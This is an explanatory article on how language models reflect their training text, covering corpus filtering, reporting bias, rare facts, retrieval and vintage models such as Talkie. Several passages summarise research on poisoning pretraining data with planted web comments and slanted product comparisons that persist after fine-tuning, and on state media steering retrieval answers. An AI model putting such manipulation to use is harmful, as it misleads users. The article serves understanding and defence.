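# Language models as indirect, biased reflections of their training text, and how that text can be manipulated

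## How events become text, and text becomes an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that predict which piece of text comes next in a passage. A developer trains a model on a very large body of writing, called the training corpus, by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that writing. The corpus is the model's only source for most of what it later describes. For example, a model can answer a question about a flood in a distant town because somebody wrote about the flood, a program copied the page, and a developer kept the copy.

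Each of these steps loses some text and makes extra copies of other text, and people with an interest in the outcome can interfere with several of them. How much the model's answer reveals about the flood depends on these losses, copies and interference.

### From the event to the corpus

Most events leave no text, and writers omit much that they consider too obvious to mention. What they do put online becomes available for training when a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, reaches it. The best-known archive of such pages is Common Crawl, which a non-profit foundation of the same name publishes roughly once a month. The June 2026 archive contains 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Only 479 million of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, so a page that stays online can be archived repeatedly.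 Publishers can keep the crawler out with a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors should not access.

Raw crawls make poor training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report, describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, processed crawls to build Dolma 3, the corpus for its open model Olmo 3. The institute started from 104 crawls that ended in December 2024.

| Stage of the Dolma 3 web data | Documents left |
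|---|---|
| Crawled | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and English-language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The final mix thus holds about one document for every eighty in the crawls. Before any filtering, software must extract the readable text from each page's code and discard menus and other boilerplate. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared two extraction programs with the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on the output of either program scored at least 2.5 points higher on a core set of tests than models trained on the ready-made files.

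The rule-based filters then drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or common spam phrases. The language filter removes everything not in English, whatever its quality, so an event that only Bengali newspapers covered disappears from Dolma 3 at this point. Deduplication then removes extra copies, since two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others.

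Next, a small program called a quality filter scores each page. The institute trained it to distinguish two sets of text. One contained answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, along with conversations between users and chatbots, some of them machine-generated. The other was a sample of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, whether or not the explanation is true.

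The institute also sorted the pages into 24 topics. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures of these topics, then fitted a statistical model to their test results to decide how much of each topic to use. The chosen mixture has a much larger share of science and software than the web does. Finally, although the institute had already removed the web's duplicate pages, it repeated some high-scoring pages on purpose. In the report's example, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times each.

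### Open corpora and closed ones

Dolma 3's training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, the units of text a model reads, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Common Crawl pages supply 76.1 percent of them, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent. Such totals are approximate. *SwaFlow* (2026) gives 6.35 trillion tokens for the same mix, counted with a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and with slightly less duplicate text removed.

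Anyone can download Dolma 3 and several other large corpora. Li, Fang and colleagues released DCLM-Pool, which contains everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023, unfiltered, and has 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Their filtered selection from it, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* puts the company's English corpus at more than 18.5 trillion tokens, up from 15 trillion at first release. Its companion for other languages, FineWeb-2, has about 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). All of these corpora come mainly or wholly from Common Crawl, so a site that its crawler never reached is likely to be missing from all of them. Models also wrote some of the text in open corpora. Nemotron-CC, another open corpus, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which models produced 1.9 trillion by rephrasing web pages, according to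 *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

The public knows far less about the corpora behind commercial models. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to enforce a rule requiring providers to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, which is the form's top bracket and has no upper limit. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl. It also lists pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, conversations with users who have not opted out, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. It dates the crawled material from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and does not explain this. OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" where the form calls for the most relevant domain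 names. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is much the same, but also lists licensed datasets and "acquired physical texts".

The form itself is partly to blame, because it requires sizes only within broad ranges, to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But providers also leave out information the form does require. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades the summaries, reported in *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not state which crawls they used. In its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL gives OpenAI and Anthropic grades around C for transparency, while small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus get an A or better. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured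 transparency more broadly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They found that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. They had changed some of the indicators and added companies that year, so the size of the drop should be treated with some caution.

Researchers can measure a topic's or outlet's share of a corpus only when the corpus is open. For a commercial model, they have to infer that share from how the model behaves.

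### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In the case of Olmo 3, building the base model, the model as it stands before anyone turns it into an assistant, took over 90 percent of all the computation. The model works through the corpus, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to lower the average loss over all N positions:

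$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token that comes next in the corpus and $q_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss is almost zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

A small invented example shows where this leads. Suppose the words "last year rents in the town" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed 70 times by "rose" and 30 times by "fell". If the model gives "rose" the probability q and "fell" the rest, its average loss at this point is

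$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives q = 0.7, the proportion in the corpus, and the loss there is 0.611 (with natural logarithms). Now suppose that rents in fact rose in only half of the towns, and that landlords' websites published more text than tenants did. A model that gave the true figure of 0.5 would have a higher loss, 0.693, so training would push its answer towards 0.7.

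The general result has the same form. If P is the distribution of text in the corpus and q is the model's distribution, the expected loss is H(P) + D(P‖q), which has no term for the world the text describes. H(P), the entropy of the corpus, measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can change it. D(P‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the corpus. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals P.

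This does not settle what a model will answer, for two reasons. First, real models do not reach the minimum loss. They have far fewer weights than the corpus has tokens, so they have to rely on regularities that hold across many passages, which sometimes leads them to correct answers that few pages state. Second, the loss measures how well the model predicts the next token given everything before it, so the wording of a question affects the answer. If the corpus contains a thousand landlords' pages and one table from a statistical office, a question worded as a statistician would word it can get an answer based on the table. A skewed corpus biases answers most when the question gives the model little else to go on.

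### Four factors

The distance between the world and the corpus has several causes, and it helps to separate them. For some kind of event or fact x, its share of the text is roughly

$$\text{share}(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\, r(x)\, k(x)\, c(x)$$

where p is how often x occurs in the world, r the chance that someone writes it down, k the chance that the page is kept, that is, survives crawling, extraction and filtering, and c the number of copies.

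Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coast has one stormy day in a hundred. People report on 90 percent of the stormy days and 1 percent of the calm ones, half of all pages survive, and each storm report appears three times. Multiplying these rates gives 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.0135 for storms and 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.00495 for calm days, so storms make up 73 percent of the text but only 1 percent of the days. The survival rate doesn't affect this share because it is the same for both kinds of page. A filter that discarded nine pages in ten at random wouldn't distort the share either, but one that was more likely to remove one kind of page than the other would.

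Researchers have begun to measure some of these factors. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, break the survival of web comments into a chain of probabilities, much as k does here. Extraction kept 72 percent of the comments they inserted into copies of real pages. Filters like those of Dolma 3 kept about 7 percent of the pages whose ordinary comments had survived extraction. As for c, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, note that FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Only 58 million of the 118 million state media articles they extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2 were distinct.

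Writers rarely mention the colour of a banana, so its r is low. The developers of Talkie, a language model, cut off its corpus at the end of 1930, so k is close to zero for everything later. Governments that script the news raise r for their own version of events, and they raise c when many outlets carry the same text. Corpus builders set k through their filters and raise c when they repeat favoured pages. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material, raises c and also affects what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. The formula doesn't account for planted documents. No event lies behind them, so their p is zero and the formula gives them no share, but the planter supplies the pages directly and k determines how many get through.

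Other cases depend on what happens after the corpus is complete. False claims in training text raise the question of what a model repeats and what it acts on. Text about AI has its own r because much of it is fiction and warnings. Post-training also shapes how a model describes itself. When researchers use models in place of survey respondents, r differs from person to person because people who write online don't represent the public as a whole. Post-training shifts these answers too.

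### Post-training

A base model continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this change began before post-training, in a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens. More than half of those tokens were synthetic, including Reddit threads that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Post-training then had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the replies in example dialogues. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of replies to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own replies, and training made those that received high rewards more probable.

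These stages use much less text than pretraining but strongly affect tone, refusals, and which of several possible answers the model gives. They do not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text containing a small proportion of slanted product comparisons, then fine-tuned them on dialogues without any. The slant kept about 40 percent of its strength in the smallest model and under 15 percent in the larger ones. Even the larger models are tiny by commercial standards. A developer who does not know that a slant exists also cannot check whether it is gone.

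### Answers from weights and answers from retrieval

Many chatbots can also look things up. In retrieval, the system turns the user's question into a search, picks some of the results, and puts their text in the prompt before the model answers. The model's weights don't change, but it now bases its predictions on a prompt that includes those pages, and they can outweigh what it learned in training. Li, Haider and colleagues tested this with questions about territorial disputes and found that articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims.

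An answer from retrieval depends on a handful of pages, so one bad page near the top of the search results can make it wrong, even when the training corpus contained thousands of better ones. The risk is greatest on subjects that few reliable sites cover. But these errors are easy to trace and fix, because the system can show its sources, an operator can block a site, and a newspaper's correction takes effect as soon as the search engine indexes it.

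An answer from the weights draws on a vast number of pages, which usually dilutes the effect of any single bad one. But the weights hold no list of sources, so nobody can look up which pages contributed to a particular sentence. Deleting a page from the web or the corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it. Developers can train the model further to counteract the page's effect, or leave the text out of the next corpus if they also find the copies on other sites. Graf and colleagues note that developers may have to retrain an existing model from scratch to be sure of removing the effect.

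A model that searches the web still relies on what it learned in training to word the query, choose among the results and fill in what the pages leave out. Blocking a site from its searches therefore doesn't remove the influence of any older copy of the site's text in the training corpus.

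## The colours of bananas and sheep: what writers leave unsaid

People rarely write down what their readers already know. A farmer may mention the one black sheep in a flock but has little reason to add that the others are white, so black sheep appear in text out of proportion to their numbers. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. This bias enters the formula above through r.

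Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the examples that later papers often reuse. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, in which "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. They also compared mentions of crashes with US travel statistics for 2006.

| Vehicle | Miles per crash | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
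|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

A motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash per mile as a plane, yet plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The last column is only a rough rate, since web pages also include crashes from other years, other countries and films.

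Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which is why people mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. People also prefer to write about what interests them. Common things can still appear more often in text than rare ones. "Brown hair" is more frequent than "red hair" in the web text, although red hair is mentioned far out of proportion to how common it is. And people write constantly about ordinary acts such as speaking and laughing. So no single correction factor would turn frequencies in text into frequencies in the world.

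The sheep show how large the distortion can get. Suppose that 95 percent of sheep are white and 5 percent black, and that writers mention the colour of 1 percent of the white sheep and 40 percent of the black ones. The share of colour mentions that call a sheep black is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.0200}{0.0295} \approx 0.68.$$

White sheep outnumber black ones 19 to 1, so black sheep will appear more often in text if writers are more than 19 times as likely to mention the colour of a black sheep as that of a white one. Here they are 40 times as likely. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong proportion.

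### Tests on models, 2020 to 2022

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) replaced such invented rates with measurements. They paid people to rate how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with phrase counts from Google Books. In the books, "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers named a colour in 5.6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in about 20 percent of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. For the objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour in the books matched the human ratings only 43.9 percent of the time. The language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 matched the ratings 42.9 and 40.4 percent of the time.

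Some mismatches have other causes. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, found that the colour most often paired with penguins in Wikipedia is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. They also tested the shape, material and size of objects. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and they concluded that the remedy lay in the data.

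Models could exaggerate rare events even more than text does. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used US statistics to estimate how often people do things such as breathe, eat and die over a lifetime. They compared these estimates with phrase counts and the scores three models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". The models were more accurate than the counts on some common actions, including eating and blinking, but overstated dying even more than the text did. Overall, the models' scores were further from the real frequencies, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.08 to 3.77, against 2.94 for the counts. These results are stronger evidence that the models overstated rare events than that training amplified the bias, because the phrase counts came from a different corpus from the models' training text. Also, a model's score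 for the next word is not quite an estimate of how often something happens.

All of these models were small. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the colour test on models with up to 540 billion parameters (another name for weights). They had each model complete sentences like "It is known that most bananas have the color", usually after showing it a few worked examples. The results below are for objects with one typical colour, after five examples.

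| Source of the answer | Correct colour |
|---|---|
| Phrase counts from Google Books | 43.9% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 19.7% |
| Largest GPT-3 | 82.3% |
| Smallest PaLM | 53.0% |
| Largest PaLM | 80.8% |

As PaLM grew, its colour rankings moved towards people's judgments and slightly away from the phrase counts. For colour, at least, this contradicts Zhang and colleagues' finding that size doesn't matter. But the bias remained. Without worked examples, the largest PaLM fell to 53.0 percent, and both large models' colour rankings were still closer to the text than to people's judgments. The examples seem to have helped by showing the models what kind of answer to give.

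Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found a related weakness. They gave five models pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities each model assigned to them. When one sentence described an impossible event ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the models gave the sensible sentence a higher probability in 93 to 98 percent of pairs. When the event was unlikely but possible ("The boy tutored the nanny"), the figure fell to 74 to 84 percent, while people's ratings favoured the likelier event in 95 percent of pairs.

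Reporting bias is one plausible reason the models did worse on the unlikely pairs. Writers almost never describe laptops buying things, which makes the impossible sentences easier to rule out. Telling likely events from unlikely ones requires knowing how often each happens relative to the other, and reporting bias distorts those frequencies. The unlikely pairs were also less clear-cut for people, whose ratings of the two sentences differed only half as much as they did for the impossible pairs. Larger models did better on the unlikely pairs, though even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did not match people.

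### How a model can do better than the counts

A phrase count includes every use of "black sheep", whereas a model predicts each word from the words before it. Suppose writers mention a million sheep at the rates above, so that a corpus calls sheep black 20,000 times and white 9,500 times. Suppose the corpus also contains 100 sentences that begin "Most sheep are", and 95 of them continue with "white". The model minimises its loss after those three words by giving "white" a probability of 0.95, however often "black sheep" appears elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may benefit in this way from words such as "most", or from longer passages that phrase counts miss, but they did not test either explanation.

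Writers also convey obvious facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. A program that counts plain statements learns little from such sentences. A language model has to predict words like "but", which is easier if it has learned what normally happens. Shwartz and Choi tried using the "but" pattern to help early models choose the likelier of two outcomes, but it usually made the results worse because the models handled negation poorly.

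A larger model can only use such clues if writers include them. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1 percent of the image captions in LAION-2B, a large public collection, give the position of one visible object relative to another. Colour is easier to learn from captions than the meaning of "before", because a black shoe and a black horse share a visible colour, while scenes captioned "before a game" and "before an exam" have little in common visually.

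They tested 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, of different sizes and trained on different amounts of data. More computation improved counting only slowly and didn't help with questions about position or about before and after. Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Instructions that asked for a negation raised the number of captions containing one from 2 in 100 to 52 in 100.

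The newest models in that comparison date from 2024, and the best of them had overcome much of the problem. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 percent on position and 64.7 percent on negation, while people scored 100 percent on both. OpenAI keeps o1's training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether better captions caused the improvement.

More recent work suggests that models have often learned the unstated fact but fail to use it. Someone who wants to wash a car has to take the car along, even if the car wash is close enough to walk to, and few people would bother to write that down. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems with unstated requirements like this. The models often overlooked the requirement and did calculations with irrelevant numbers in the question. They were more likely to make this mistake when the question contained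 more such numbers. When the researchers removed the original framing from some of the failed problems, the same models could often supply the missing common sense.

### Facts that few pages mention

Writers mention the colour of sheep often enough, but not in proportion to how common each colour is. By contrast, few pages give the birthplace of a minor poet, so a model may get it wrong even if all of those pages are right.

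Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on quiz questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000. The count is crude, since only a third of the documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

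Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus and hardly at all on those that had few, which suggests that accuracy depended on the documents themselves. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same link between frequency and recall across languages in OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and found that it appeared early in training.

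Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data would help much, because five separately built corpora covered the quiz facts in very similar proportions. Extrapolating from BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. When they instead added three Wikipedia paragraphs from a search to each prompt, models no longer did badly on rare facts, although the search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for those facts.

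Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, the scores roughly follow

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. Ten times as many works on a topic therefore raise the score about as much as doubling the size of the model, since 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2. The formula explains 60 percent of the variation. It relies on the catalogue as a stand-in for training data that the researchers could not inspect.

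Models that can't recall a real reference tend to give something common instead. The smallest Llama model produced nine political science references, and eight of them were the same famous book with different publication years.

Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest open model in the study, had almost no correlation with topic frequency. The model scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, but this contrast exaggerates the effect of frequency. OpenAlex lists only 32 works on rural dropout, so the ten references requested would be almost a third of them.

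A wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact, then asked about the fact without that text. With the text, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 94.5 percent on the least-visited pages and 99.5 percent on the most-visited. But when it answered plain questions about these stored facts without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Letting it reason first added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

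Outside the well-covered parts of Wikipedia, the gaps are much larger. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking in both Arabic and English. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 percent of the facts were unknown, and at least 58 percent were unknown even among the most popular tenth. The models mostly lacked the same facts, as one would expect if they learned from similar web text, though sets of missing facts this large would overlap heavily by chance anyway.

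Aijaz and colleagues argue that the knowledge is missing rather than hard to retrieve, because the models almost never produced the right answer in eight attempts. But unlike Calderon and colleagues, they did not give the models the original passage, so the models may have stored some of these facts. Their models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the two results are compatible.

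Even when a leading model can recall something about an obscure subject, it may leave out part of the answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects on which accounts differ. The three strongest gave at least one verified answer in more than 97 percent of cases, but their answers were often incomplete. Extra reasoning helped some of the leading models give complete answers, but it could make smaller models omit the less prominent account.

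## Talkie: a model that has read almost nothing written after 1930

The gaps in what a model can recall are usually scattered across many obscure subjects. A developer can also create one large gap on purpose by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model is called a "vintage" language model, a term from the researcher Owain Evans. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that was the largest vintage model its developers knew of. Its corpus contains 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, about one twenty-third the size of Dolma 3's training mix. The developers set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

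### The web-trained twin

The developers also trained a model on FineWeb, Hugging Face's corpus of modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation as Talkie. Any differences between the two models should therefore come mainly from their training text. Two commercial models would make a much weaker comparison because they also differ in size, design and post-training.

Comparing Talkie with the model trained on FineWeb shows the combined effect of all the differences between their corpora, including date. FineWeb contains computer code and pages written for casual readers, while Talkie's corpus contains patents, case law and many scanning errors. A third model, trained on modern text with artificial scanning errors, would help separate the effect of those errors from the rest.

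In standard tests, Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on knowledge, but many of the questions were about things nobody could have known in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects explain the rest.

The remaining questions are also in modern English, which could put a vintage model at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this with common-sense questions in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene. They kept questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite them in the style and setting of the years before 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". With the rewritten questions,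 the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent correct, while the researchers' own vintage model, TypewriterLM, rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent. Talkie barely changed, from 51.2 to 52.3 percent, so modern wording probably explains little of its gap.

### Later events and unfamiliar tasks

Levine and colleagues also measured how unexpected later history is to Talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated the model's "surprisingness" for each one:

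$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 q_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here B is the length of the description in bytes, which in English is close to the number of characters. The score is the pretraining loss in different units. Small differences in score correspond to large differences in probability. If one 100-byte description scores 1.0 and another scores 1.5, the second is 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times less likely under the model.

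Talkie's average rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and included a modern model, Llama 3.1, for comparison. The vintage models' scores rose around their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1's stayed flat or fell slightly for recent decades. This suggests that the rise doesn't just reflect descriptions of recent events being harder to predict. Part of the rise came shortly before the cutoff, probably because people keep writing about an event for decades, and a corpus that ends in 1930 contains only a year or so of writing about 1929.

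The measure does not distinguish unexpected events from unfamiliar words. A sentence about the transistor will score as surprising because the word dates from the 1940s, whether or not a reader in 1930 could have foreseen the device.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* quotes the chat version of Talkie predicting that Europe would have a billion inhabitants, with railways crossing the continent and steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Talkie answered no when asked whether a second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The same answer included a warning about "smouldering animosities" and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints.

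These answers are not reliable samples of opinion in 1930. The fastest liners of that year already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the ten-day steamship probably comes from older text. The historian Benjamin Breen reports the same problem in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. He asked 100 separate copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply to a question about the American president named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and another named James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to follow. Removing text written after 1930 doesn't make the model answer as if it were 1930. Unless the prompt points to a particular year, the answer can draw on any part of the corpus.

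Talkie's corpus contains no computer code, so it can be used to test whether a model can do something its training text never described. Levine and colleagues gave vintage and web-trained models of several sizes a set of Python programming problems, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with more training computation. Their correct solutions were all either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The developers take this as a sign that the model has learned something about inverse operations,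 but a single changed character is weak evidence.

Talkie's developers planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Studies from September 2026 still used the 13-billion-parameter version.

### What got past the cutoff

Text from after 1930 can enter a historical corpus when a library has the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues built a filter to drop documents containing anachronistic words and phrases, but it missed some. When a user asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second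 World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured how common such leaks are. They asked vintage models about 1,744 events and had a Gemini model judge whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't in the question. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests a leak.

| Model | Parameters | Dates of text | Earlier events described correctly | Later events described correctly |
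|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 13 billion | up to 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, chat version | 7.2 billion | 1700–1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

For Talkie, the last column amounts to about nine events out of 1,025. When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, Talkie's scores fell to 34.5 percent for earlier events and zero for later ones. TimeCapsule's perfect record on later events is weak evidence about its corpus, because it could hardly describe any earlier events either.

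They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to how libraries catalogue journals and other series. The recorded date can be the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s passes the filter if the first one appeared before 1913. Checking each volume's date could catch these leaks. Later social attitudes could also leak into a corpus, and a quiz about events would not reveal them.

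Leaks matter most when someone uses a vintage model to test for foresight. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A few misdated physics textbooks could give such a model the answer.

Scanning errors also damage the training text. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to turn images of pages into text. Conventional programs garble pages with complicated layouts or poor printing, and one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* came out barely readable. In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would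 leak into the training text, so Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system.

Post-training added further modern influence. Ordinary example dialogues would have taught Talkie the habits of a modern assistant, so the developers made their own from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. These taught the model to answer in the style of the period but not to follow instructions well. The developers then used preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which raised Talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

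After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites. The developers acknowledge that an AI judge inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. The manuals, one of which dates from 1859, also affect its style. Breen notes that the base model was trained on plenty of text from the 1920s, while the chat version sounds more like a late Victorian parlour. An odd phrase in a chat answer could therefore come from the main corpus, the manuals or Claude.

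### Other vintage models

TypewriterLM shows how far developers can go to keep modern text out of a model's training. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens, 97.7 percent of them from books in Harvard's library collections. Luo and colleagues built a new tokenizer from this text and removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices. For post-training, they required every example answer to use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote the instructions for the rest.

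TypewriterLM recalls much less than Talkie, but the stricter method may not be the cause. TypewriterLM is also smaller and was trained on about a fifth as much text, and its base version already scored lower than Talkie's on most tests.

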